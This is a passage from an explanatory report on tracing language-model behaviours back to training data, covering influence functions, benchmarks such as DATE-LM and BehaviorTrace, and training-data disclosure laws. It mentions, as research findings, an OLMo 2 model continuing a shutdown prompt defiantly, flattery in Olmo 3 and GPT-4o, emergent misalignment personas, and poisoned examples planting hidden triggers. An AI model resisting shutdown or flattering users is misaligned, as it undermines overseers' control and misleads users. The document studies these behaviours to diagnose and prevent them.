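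The number of training runs needed for even good approximations grows at least in proportion to the number of examples, so researchers don't use them to credit single documents in a large corpus. These methods are more practical for dividing credit among a few sources or copyright owners.

These methods can give very different results for the same example, even when training involves no randomness or error. In the table, a positive number means the 10 raises the prediction.

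| Method | Comparison | Effect of the 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | All four numbers, or only 1, 2 and 3 | 2 |
| Influence function | A small change in the weight of the 10, scaled up to removal | 1.5 |
| Half-size subsets | Average over pairs with the 10, minus average over pairs without it | 4 |
| Shapley value | Average over all orders, if the model predicts 0 before it has any data | 4.67 |

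The 10 matters more in small subsets because they contain fewer other numbers. A developer who wants to know what deleting a document would do needs the first row, while a company dividing payments among data owners might prefer the last. An influence score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, keep the idea of subsets but avoid the retraining. Their method has four steps:

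1. Assign the training examples to many random, overlapping subsets.
2. Leave the model's weights fixed and train a small add-on for each subset. The add-on uses the model's activations to adjust its outputs, so that it predicts that subset better while changing little on other text.
3. Apply each add-on to the response under study and record how much the loss falls.
4. Find a small set of examples whose individual influences would explain the results for all the subsets.

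The last step resembles finding a few contaminated blood samples by testing mixtures of them. The largest experiment had about 11.4 million examples but only 1,000 subsets, so countless combinations of influences could explain the results. The method chooses a combination in which nearly all the influences are zero. For a model with 1.38 billion weights, Dagli and colleagues' method took 9.9 hours on one GPU, compared with an estimated 52.3 hours for a gradient-based method.

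This speed depends on assuming that influences add up and that only a few examples matter. The second assumption may be wrong for some of the behaviours people most want to explain. In the Olmo 3 case, about 75,000 randomly chosen preference pairs produced the full increase in flattery, so a short list of responsible examples would have been misleading. Dagli and colleagues fitted the add-ons without retraining the model, but they checked the resulting influence scores against retraining on subsets of the data.

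Dagli and colleagues gave OLMo 2, a model with 7 billion weights, the opening "When humans try to shut me down, I will", and it continued defiantly. The method traced this continuation to advice for federal contractors on what to do in a US government shutdown. This could be a real influence through a shared word, as in Anthropic's smallest model, or a mistake by the method, and a ranking alone cannot show which.

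### From single responses to concepts

All of these methods can be misled by wording when they start from a single response. If the response is a flattering answer about a poem, the top-ranked examples may be about poetry rather than flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by tracing a concept inside the model, instead of a single response, back to training examples.

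Researchers first find a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to the behaviour. This direction can come from a probe (a simple classifier trained on the activations) or from a sparse autoencoder like the one that revealed the "toxic persona" in GPT-4o. They then estimate how each training example affects the model's activity along that direction. To do this with the influence function, they replace g_test with the gradient of that activity.

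Kowal and colleagues also show that some much simpler probe-based methods approximate this calculation and run more than ten times faster. In tests on emergent misalignment and on real post-training data, both the original calculation and the approximations performed about as well as ordinary influence functions. The results depend on the chosen direction, so if a probe meant to detect flattery actually responds to politeness, the method will find training examples that made the model polite.

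Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, traced a simplified model of a decision back to training examples. They fitted a linear formula that uses 75 internal features to predict how strongly Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct tends to refuse a request. Then they took one training step on each of 200 fine-tuning examples in turn and calculated how the formula's coefficients would change.

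This can reveal side effects, such as when a training example about one kind of harm mainly changes how the model treats another. But the formula was a crude summary of the model. On a mixture of harmful and harmless requests, it predicted refusals correctly 69.6% of the time, compared with 68% for always guessing the more common outcome.

### Matching text

A much simpler method is to search the training data for the same words as the response. OLMoTrace, a tool from 2025, can do this across trillions of tokens for open models whose training text is available.

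It relies on an index called a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", for example, the two positions where "ana" begins are next to each other in the index. To find a phrase, the program repeatedly halves the part of the list it is searching, so searching a corpus of a trillion tokens takes only about 40 comparisons.

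According to Barez and colleagues, the tool starts at each word of the response and uses this index to find the longest passage from there that appears verbatim in the corpus. It adjusts the ends so that no passage cuts a word in half or runs across a full stop or line break, and discards any passage that lies within a longer one. It then links the remaining passages to the documents that contain them. In a short biography of Celine Dion, it matched phrases such as "Charlemagne, Quebec, Canada, Dion began".

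A match between a model's response and a training document proves that the words are in the corpus, but not that the document caused the response. The model may have learned the fact from other documents, or put together a common phrase without learning it from any particular source.

Dagli and colleagues leaked mathematics test problems into a model's training data, then searched for the copies with a method that compares the meaning and wording of texts. The method found 89.8% of the copies for problems the model had memorised and 94.2% for those it had not. It was therefore good at finding duplicates, but its results did not show whether the duplicates had affected the model.

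A document can also influence a response without sharing any text with it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model translating an English passage about playing frisbee with a dog into Chinese. Influence functions pointed to training text about a singer's career, in which a Chinese translation followed each English sentence. Text like this could teach a model to translate, but a search for matching words would have missed it.

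### Who can run these methods

The methods need different parts of the training history.

| Method | Weights | Training data | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining, datamodels, Shapley values | None | All of it | The training recipe and many training runs |
| Influence functions, including the Bayesian and concept versions | Final model, plus the pre-trained model when tracing through fine-tuning | The examples to score and a representative sample | A probe or feature for the concept version |
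| TRAK | Several models or checkpoints | The examples to score and a representative sample | None |
| TracIn | Several checkpoints | The examples to score | Learning rates |
| Trajectory methods | Checkpoints from throughout the run | All of it, in order | Learning rates |
| STRIDE | Final model | All of it | None |
| Reverse training | Final model | The examples to score | None |
| OLMoTrace | None | All of it, indexed | The response |

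A developer that kept its training records can in principle use any of these methods, if it can afford to. Outside researchers can do so for open projects such as Apertus, Olmo and Pythia, which is why most published results concern such models. A deployer who downloads only the weights cannot trace a behaviour to the original training data, but it can score its own fine-tuning examples to find out whether they caused a problem that appeared after fine-tuning.

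A deployer that has downloaded the model's weights could also calculate an influence score for any public document it suspects of causing the behaviour. The formula gives a score to any text, including text the model was not trained on, so a high score would mean only that training on the document could affect the behaviour. Researchers use membership inference to study whether a document was in the training data.

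Customers who use a model through a paid interface can search a public corpus for the words of a response, but even if they find a match, they don't know whether the developer trained the model on that corpus.

The computer calculates gradients at every training step and then discards them, so some of the most useful information is lost unless the developer saves it. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) describes a way to keep a compressed gradient for each example during training. This added 2.6% to the time needed to fine-tune a model with 1 billion weights, and 11.3% for one with 6.9 billion. A developer that doesn't do this can later recalculate gradients only for the checkpoints it saved.

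Even with complete records, these methods would leave out much of the pipeline. They estimate the effects of training examples, the D in weights = A(D, w, h, r), and usually treat the hyperparameters and rewards as fixed. Reinforcement learning is especially difficult because the model generates its own examples during training, and changing a reward changes which examples it generates next. Dagli and colleagues leave reinforcement learning as an open problem for their method. OpenAI found the reward behind ChatGPT's goblins without these methods, by comparing the scores of saved responses.

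## How far can those traces be trusted?

Attribution methods score every training example, whether or not the scores are right. To test a method, researchers check whether its scores identify a cause they planted, or whether they predict what happens when the data is changed and the model retrained. The best method predicts the results of retraining almost perfectly, but only for small random deletions from a training run that researchers can repeat exactly. Attribution is much less reliable when many examples teach the same thing or when the model learned through reinforcement learning.

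### How researchers test attribution

The simplest way to test a tracing method is to plant a cause. Researchers add training examples that teach the model something it could not have learned elsewhere, such as an invented fact, and check whether the method ranks those examples at the top. Because they know the right answer, they can easily spot a mistake. But planted examples tend to be few and to contain unusual words, which makes them easier to find than the causes of a trait such as flattery.

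In leave-out retraining, researchers delete the top-ranked examples, retrain the model and measure how much the behaviour changes. They compare this with the effect of deleting the same number of random examples, because any deletion can change a model slightly. This tests causation directly, but it misses examples that have substitutes. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on Wikipedia, then trained another without the sentences that mention both halves of certain facts, such as Warsaw and Poland, and without many of the sentences that mention only one half. The share of well-documented facts that the model got right fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The second model may still have learned some facts from related text, or from mentions that the filter missed.

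The standard measure is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which researchers calculate in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training data.
2. Add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset. This total is the prediction.
3. Train a model on each subset, preferably several times with different seeds, and measure its average behaviour.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predictions and the measurements.

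An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its ranking was no better than chance.

LDS doesn't measure whether predicted effects are the right size. In the earlier example of a model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the influence scores are −3, −2, −1 and 6. Adding the scores in each pair puts all six possible pairs in the right order, so the LDS is 1. But deleting the 3 and the 10 lowers the model's prediction by 2.5, twice the 1.25 that the influence function predicts.

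Adding up individual scores also leaves out interactions between examples. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case where the correct individual scores add up to the same total for every subset. LDS is then undefined, even though a formula that includes interactions predicts every result correctly.

Random variation between training runs distorts the score too. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, give a formula for a version of LDS that uses ordinary correlation instead of ranks:

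observed score = true score / √(1 + λ/R)

R is the number of training runs per subset, and λ is the variance caused by training randomness divided by the variance caused by the choice of subset. For a small image classifier, λ was typically 3.43, so a perfect method would score only about 0.48 with one run per subset and 0.77 with five. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from a few repeated runs and correct for it. This gave equally accurate scores with a half to a fifth as many runs.

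Even so, LDS takes so much computation that researchers rarely use it on large models. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) reports training a model with half a billion weights on 100 subsets for each dataset. LDS also tests random deletions, whereas a developer investigating a behaviour usually wants to know the effect of deleting the few top-ranked examples.

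### Do influence functions work on language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, answered mostly no. Their paper appeared in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-technology conference, in November 2025. They fine-tuned two chat models with 7 billion weights, Llama 2 and Mistral, and gave three influence methods three tasks:

- **Harmful data:** find the harmful examples that had made a model comply with harmful requests.
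- **Categories:** match a test question to training examples of the same type, such as sentences expressing the same emotion.
- **Hidden triggers:** find the poisoned examples that contain the same trigger phrase as the test prompt.

The baseline was a much simpler method called representation similarity, which compares the model's activations on the test example with its activations on each training example and does not account for how training works. The table shows how accurately each method identified the most influential training examples for Llama 2.

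| Task | Influence methods | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful data, 50% of the dataset | 92.5–95.0% | 97.5% |
| Harmful data, 8% of the dataset | 0.1–7.3% | 97.7% |
| Emotions | 26.7–33.2% | 88.5% |
| Grammar exercises | 14.0–39.0% | 100% |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0–99.0% | 100% |
| One trigger phrase | 72.0–73.0% | 100% |
| Five trigger phrases | 26.0–42.6% | 100% |

The influence methods failed when the harmful examples were rare, which is when a developer would most need help. One method traced instructions for insider trading to advice about recycling paper.

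One of the three explanations Li and colleagues offer is approximation error. In a large model with few important directions, damping makes the inverse Hessian close to I/λ (λ here is the damping constant, not the noise ratio above), so the Hessian contributes almost nothing and the calculation reduces to comparing gradients. Another explanation is that fine-tuning may not have reached the minimum that the formula assumes, which makes the gradients unreliable.

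The third explanation, which they consider the most fundamental, is that changes in weights don't necessarily correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights the same distance, 0.13 on the scale they used. The attack success rate hardly changed with the harmless data but rose by more than 90 percentage points with the harmful data. This argument is weaker than it looks, because influence functions multiply the movement of the weights by the gradient of the test loss, so the direction of that movement matters as well as the distance.

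The comparison also favours representation similarity. Li and colleagues treated training examples as influential if they belonged to the same category as the test example, so a method that detects similar text will do well by that standard even if it can't identify causes. They did train new models on the examples each method selected in the category task. For emotions and grammar, the examples selected by representation similarity produced the better models, but a useful training example did not necessarily cause a particular response.

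### The DATE-LM benchmark

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with simpler alternatives on practical tasks. No method was best on every task, and the simpler alternatives often did as well or better.

One task was to choose pre-training data for a model with 1 billion weights. In the later of two training stages, randomly chosen data gave an average test score of 49.8. Data chosen by comparing gradients gave 50.3 and took about 11 times as much computing. Data chosen by a classifier that rates pages for educational value gave 50.6 and took almost no extra computing.

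In another task, the methods had to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among about 10,000 harmless ones. Jiao and colleagues then made the task harder by adding examples of safe responses, such as refusals, to unsafe requests. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the score of LESS, a gradient-based attribution method, fell from 0.627 to 0.372 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights. The score for representation similarity fell from 0.989 to 0.585. The score for WildGuard, a classifier built to detect unsafe text, barely changed, from 0.827 to 0.817. The attribution methods often flagged refusals as harmful because they looked similar to the content being refused.

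Attribution did better at tracing facts. In earlier tests, a keyword search called BM25 often performed best, because the supporting documents shared words with the question. Jiao and colleagues removed this advantage by changing names in the training data, for example from Microsoft to Google, so the model learned a false fact. For a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, LESS put 50% of the supporting documents in its top 50, compared with 38% for representation similarity and 31% for keyword search. For the largest model, the best gradient method and representation similarity were nearly tied at 63%. Removing highly ranked documents and retraining also changed the model's answers, which is better evidence of causation than the ranking alone.

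### What the best results require

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) report much better results. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, then retrained it with different random 1% subsets of the data removed. Their method predicted the resulting losses with an LDS of 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

MAGIC calculates the influence of the data exactly. It works backwards through the training run, step by step, to find how a small change in each example's weight would have affected the final result. It does not assume that training reached a minimum. Ilyas and Engstrom also fixed the model's initial weights and the order of the data, so that only the deletions could change the outcome. The method therefore predicts how deletions would affect one particular model, whereas most others estimate the average effect over many runs.

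Tracing each behaviour with this method takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, and the developer must be able to reproduce the training run. Training must also respond smoothly to small changes in the data, which standard procedures often don't. The predictions get worse as more data is deleted, because the calculation assumes small changes. None of the experiments covered the full pre-training of a large language model.

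Sindlinger and colleagues tested pre-training directly, with small models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They removed all the sentences they could find that contained a grammatical pattern, retrained the model and confirmed that it no longer handled certain test sentences correctly. Then they checked whether influence functions, applied to the original model, ranked the removed sentences highly. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked sentences contained the pattern. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "the boy hurt himself" and at most 35% for facts.

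Many of the other highly ranked sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn to use "himself". But for facts, 66% of the top sentences from the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. A developer reading the list would often find sentences that were about the right subject but did not state the fact.

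Tracing is harder when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion weights on invented facts and varied how many documents taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK found that document about 90% of the time. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10% of them. EK-FAC's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that imitated the wording of the test question reduced TRAK's success rate to nearly zero.

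Yu and colleagues found that only a few tokens in each document carried the relevant information, and that averaging over the whole document buried them. The usual loss makes this worse:

gradient of the usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of the log-odds loss

Once a model has learned a fact well enough to give the correct token a probability of 0.99, the usual loss shrinks that token's gradient to a hundredth of what it would be under the log-odds loss. Yu and colleagues switched to the log-odds loss and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. With these changes, several methods found a larger share of the correct documents, an increase of 35 to 72 percentage points. Changing the loss also improved results by up to 4.9 times on a separate benchmark that used retraining.

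All these tests assume that nobody is trying to fool the method. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, studied models trained jointly by several participants, such as hospitals that keep their own data. They found that one participant could substantially inflate its measured contribution without reducing the model's accuracy, which matters if participants are paid according to those measurements.

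### BehaviorTrace: a test in reinforcement learning

*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) released BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution in reinforcement learning. A rollout is a response the model writes during training.

Nautiyal taught Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights, to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with the nonsense word "QZXBT". Nautiyal first introduced the association by fine-tuning the model on ten examples, then ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning. During the first 200 steps, about half of the responses were eligible for a bonus, which they received if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method was supposed to find the responses that had received the bonus.

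To check whether the bonus mattered, Nautiyal used results from an earlier version of the experiment, in which the bonus was available throughout training. Removing the rewarded responses and retraining lowered the share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other responses had no effect.

The main experiment also had three runs, which differed only in their random seeds. On 20 test prompts, the final models produced the planted word 100%, 40% and 70% of the time. Nautiyal then used several attribution methods to rank the training responses, and measured what share of the top-ranked responses had received the bonus. As a control, he ranked the training responses by gradient size alone, which uses no information about the planted behaviour.

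| Ranking method | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the gradient for "QZXBT" | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TRAK-style method | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| TracIn | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The attribution methods did more than four times as well as chance. But the control, which used gradient size alone, did about as well as they did, and beat all of them for two of the three seeds.

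The explanation lies in how this kind of reinforcement learning, called GRPO, turns rewards into updates. The model writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and the program calculates

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If every response in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The bonus made rewards differ within groups, so steps that contained rewarded responses tended to have larger gradients. The methods were finding the steps in which the model had learned something, rather than the responses from which it had learned the planted word. When Nautiyal looked only at early steps with nonzero gradients, every method did about as well as random guessing. He had recorded only one gradient per step, shared by all its responses, so the methods could hardly have done better.

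He therefore calculated a separate gradient for each response. The training logs had not kept the text, so he had to use new responses from a saved checkpoint. Differences in how probable the model found each response distorted the results. By that point, the models produced the planted word in 82–93% of responses, so they gave a low probability to responses without it. Ranking responses by their average token probability identified the ones with the planted word at least as well as any gradient method.

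After correcting for fluency, Nautiyal measured how often each method ranked a response with the planted word above one without it. Random ranking would score 0.5.

| Measure | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient direction | 0.486 | 0.624 | 0.629 |
| Gradient size | 0.726 | 0.524 | 0.737 |

With only seed 0, a researcher would conclude that the direction of the gradient carries no information about the behaviour. Seed 1 suggests the opposite, but when the same model wrote a new batch of responses, its score for direction fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was not clearly above chance. Before the experiment, Nautiyal had required direction to beat both chance and gradient size, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met that standard. Seed 1 came closest, but its interval was 0.152 wide, so he counted the result as inconclusive.

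One signal did hold for all three seeds. Nautiyal compared the gradient of the planted word itself with a target gradient taken from places where the word occurred in real responses. Their cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones, was 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295. It disappeared or became negative when he built the target by inserting the word at the start of a reply. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that a few tokens carry the relevant information. But "QZXBT" is a single token in Nautiyal's set-up, and it is unknown whether the signal would hold for a trait such as flattery, which can be spread over a whole response.

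In BehaviorTrace, one independent researcher tested one small model, one planted behaviour and one form of reinforcement learning. Searching for "QZXBT" and checking the reward records would have found nearly all the responses that caused the behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show how well attribution works on behaviours that a search can't detect. It does show that a single run without controls can make an attribution method look successful when it isn't.

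### Tracing emergent misalignment

A trace can also be plausible without establishing a cause. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the persona features they had found in four open models. The top results included many stories and posts about villains, manipulation and domination.

The documents came from a public collection, because the developers of the four models had not released their pre-training data. Nobody knows whether the models trained on these documents. The method also measures which documents activate a feature, not which documents created it.

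Vetter and colleagues tested the documents by fine-tuning models on them. Training on cleaned-up versions of the human-written text produced misaligned answers at most 4.6% of the time, and the model with that rate gave incoherent answers nearly a third of the time. They then had another model write new questions and answers based on the same documents. Training on these produced misaligned answers up to 10.8% of the time, with far fewer incoherent ones. Questions and answers based on random documents had a weaker effect.

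The subject matter therefore contributes to misalignment, but so does the question-and-answer format, the style of model-written text, or both. Vetter and colleagues state that their attribution is correlational. To test whether such documents cause the features to form, researchers would have to add or remove them during pre-training, which the team could not afford.

### When no short list of examples is responsible

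Some behaviours may have no small set of responsible examples. Suppose a model starts flattering users once it has trained on 1,000 examples that encourage flattery, and its training data contains 5,000. Removing any one of them, or even any 4,000, has no effect, although together they cause the behaviour. An attribution method would still rank the examples, but a developer who deleted the top 100 would see no change.

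Real behaviours are unlikely to have such a sharp threshold, but several experiments support the same conclusion. In Blank and colleagues' study of Olmo 3, random subsets of the preference data were enough to produce the model's flattery. Yu and colleagues' methods failed to trace facts that appeared in many documents, and Sindlinger and colleagues could not remove most of the facts they targeted.

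The argument doesn't apply to every behaviour. A few hundred poisoned documents can implant a hidden trigger, and deleting them before training would prevent it. Even a behaviour that thousands of documents contribute to can have a simple cause. In the Olmo case, the cause was which models had written the responses, and a list of individual examples would not have made that clear.

### Can attribution still guide the choice of data?

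Matlin and colleagues argue that developers should use attribution to find out what kinds of data are useful, rather than to assign responsibility to individual documents. A ranking of documents applies only to the training run it came from. But if the top documents share a property that explains their effect, a developer can test that property on new data and turn it into a filter.

A 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues traced toxic language in a model with 160 million weights. Removing the 10% of training documents with the highest influence scores reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Many documents had high scores only because they contained common words or a few odd tokens.

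Coalson and colleagues then looked for small clusters of influential tokens, which made up about 2% of the text, and discouraged the model from learning them during pre-training. This reduced toxicity by a factor of 4 to 10 in models with up to 1 billion weights, without much loss of fluency. The cause was concentrated in a small share of the tokens, though it was too widespread to remove document by document.

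This is good evidence that attribution can lead to a useful intervention. It doesn't show that the filter would work on other text, because the larger models were trained on the same collection with the same tokens marked. The study also didn't test whether a classifier that needs little compute could have found those tokens equally well, once the compute used for attribution was included. Matlin and colleagues acknowledge both gaps, and their own paper contains no new experiments.

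They also say they would be proved wrong if filters derived from attribution did no better on new data than methods that need less compute, given the same total computing budget. The DATE-LM results are a reason to doubt them, because a classifier that needs little compute matched or beat gradient-based selection. But those experiments used attribution scores to pick documents directly, so they didn't test whether a property discovered through attribution would make a better filter.

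## What do developers know and disclose about their training data?

Developers know much more about their training data than they publish, but they don't know everything in it. A web collection can contain hundreds of millions of documents, so the people who build it write rules for choosing pages and read only a few of the pages themselves.

Outside audits have found unexpected content in public training datasets. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues examined C4, a filtered copy of part of the web that Google researchers had made for training language models. Its largest source was Google's patent search site. Some of the patents were machine translations, so C4 contained machine-generated text years before chatbots became popular. It also contained examples from standard tests for language models.

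One of C4's filters deleted every page that contained a word from a list of mostly obscene terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that it removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white American English. The rule was public, but finding its effect on dialects required measuring it.

Licence records are unreliable too. For *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), Longpre, Mahari and colleagues traced the origins of more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning. They found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence more than 70% of the time and had error rates above 50%. A developer that downloads a dataset from such a site may therefore record the wrong licence.

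Synthetic data makes it harder to record provenance, meaning where data came from and what people did to it. Even the Apertus team, which named the models that generated its fine-tuning responses, couldn't know what data those models had been trained on.

Large companies may not have the information in one place either. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued over a California disclosure law. It argued in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that complying would require it to locate, collect and summarise extensive information about the datasets behind every model it had released since 2022. xAI had an interest in making this sound difficult, but a company with a complete, up-to-date record would have much less to locate.

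### How much companies volunteer

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, 20 of which concern data. Twelve of those cover how the company acquired its data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover the data's properties, such as size, languages and whether outsiders could replicate it. For each way of acquiring data, such as licensing, one indicator requires the company to name its top five sources.

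| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

IBM scored 95, including points for six indicators that no other company satisfied. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last place with 14.

The fall in the average score since 2024 overstates how much less companies disclose. In 2025, Wan and colleagues changed the indicators, set a higher standard for several of them, and scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives their scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The other nine companies averaged about 49, so adding these four lowered the average by about 8 points, roughly half of the fall.

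Some companies did become less open. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Mistral's score on the Index fell by 37 points and Meta's by 29. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on their own practices also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. When a company didn't submit a report, the researchers searched for the information themselves. They did this for Mistral, so part of its fall may reflect information they couldn't find.

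Companies tended to score poorly on disclosing how they acquired their training data and what its properties are. None adequately disclosed how much that data overlaps with the tests it uses to evaluate its models. Without that information, a customer can't tell whether a high test score reflects ability or memorised answers.

How much a company discloses seems to depend partly on who its customers are. The four companies that mainly sell to other businesses scored about five times as high, on average, as the other nine for disclosing the resources behind their models. Whether a company releases its models' weights is a weaker predictor of disclosure. The five companies that release weights scored higher on average than the others, but three of the most influential, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30.

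### What the law requires

California and the European Union now require developers to publish some information about training data. California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), took effect on 1 January 2026. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on their websites before they make a generative AI system available to Californians or substantially change one. According to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026), the law covers systems released since January 2022, including free ones. It exempts systems used only for security, for flying aircraft, or by the federal government for defence.

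The summary must address twelve topics, listed in a federal judge's ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

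Nobody knows how detailed a high-level summary has to be. An earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset", and the law firm ECJ notes that legislators replaced this with the less demanding "high-level summary". ECJ asks whether a developer could now comply with a bare list of sources that doesn't show who supplied which dataset. The law sets no penalties, so California would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair competition.

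Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content on an official form. The European Commission calls the form a "common minimal baseline" in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) describe it in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* as a six-page document with three sections. These cover general information about the model and its data, the data sources, and data processing, chiefly how the developer respected copyright holders' opt-outs and removed illegal content.

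| Information | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Sources or owners of the datasets | Public, private, scraped, user and synthetic data, in separate parts |
| Size | Number of data points, in ranges if the developer prefers | Broad ranges |
| Cleaning and filtering | Whether the developer did any, and why | Copyright refusals and illegal content |
| List of individual works | Not required | Not required |
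| Mixture proportions | Not required | Not required |
| Reward signals, hyperparameters and random seeds | Not required | Not required |

California's list is open-ended, so the state might try to demand more, but nothing in the twelve topics expressly covers the last three rows.

California legislators wrote their law to inform consumers, and EU legislators wrote theirs to help people enforce their rights over copyrighted and personal material. Neither law was meant to help people trace a model's behaviour. Under the AI Act, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". A complete summary for the April 2025 version of GPT-4o could therefore have mentioned user data without revealing that OpenAI had started to reward the model for thumbs-up ratings.

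### What companies have published

Compliance in Europe began slowly. Blankvoort and colleagues searched exhaustively for summaries but had found only five by 12 January 2026. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website run by the Dublin research group to which Blankvoort and Pandit belong, listed 80 by 2 December. It also listed 46 models that seemed to need a summary but had none that the group could find. Of these, 14 were from Google, six from Anthropic, and four each from OpenAI and IBM.

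The group calls this list preliminary. Some of the missing summaries may exist, because developers publish them in different formats and places, and finding them has been the group's biggest challenge. But a summary that specialists can't find is of little use to an artist or a journalist, and the AI Act requires developers to provide it where people would reasonably look for it.

The researchers grade each summary on 242 detailed criteria and give it two overall grades. The transparency grade reflects whether the information is clear, complete, consistent and correct. The usefulness grade reflects whether people can find the summary, understand it and act on it. The group had graded 64 of the 80 summaries by 2 December, including these:

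| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleias 1.0 | Pleias | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | Swiss AI Initiative | B+ | A+ |
| Kolibri-1 | Aleph Alpha | A+ | C+ |
| Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | NVIDIA | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
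| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI got better than a C+ for either quality. Most of the highest grades went to small developers and public projects.

These results differ a lot from those of the Transparency Index. IBM got the highest score in the Index's history, yet the Dublin group couldn't find summaries for four of its Granite models. The group also couldn't find summaries for two models from Writer, another of the Index's top three companies. xAI tied for last place in the Index, but its grades from the Dublin group are slightly better than most of Anthropic's. The Index covers many subjects besides data and gives credit for voluntary disclosure, while the Dublin group grades how well a company has filled in one form. A good result on either doesn't prove that a company's statements are true, and outsiders have to check that in other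 ways.

The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the summary requirement. On 24 August 2026, the office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such companies. Developers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The office also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other developers' models.

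Regulators may learn more this way than the public, because developers can meet most of the Act's requirements through internal and confidential documents. The AI Accountability Lab cites a Euractiv news report that the office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement in particular. Companies that fail to comply risk fines.

### xAI's lawsuit against California

xAI sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, forces it to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and is unconstitutionally vague.

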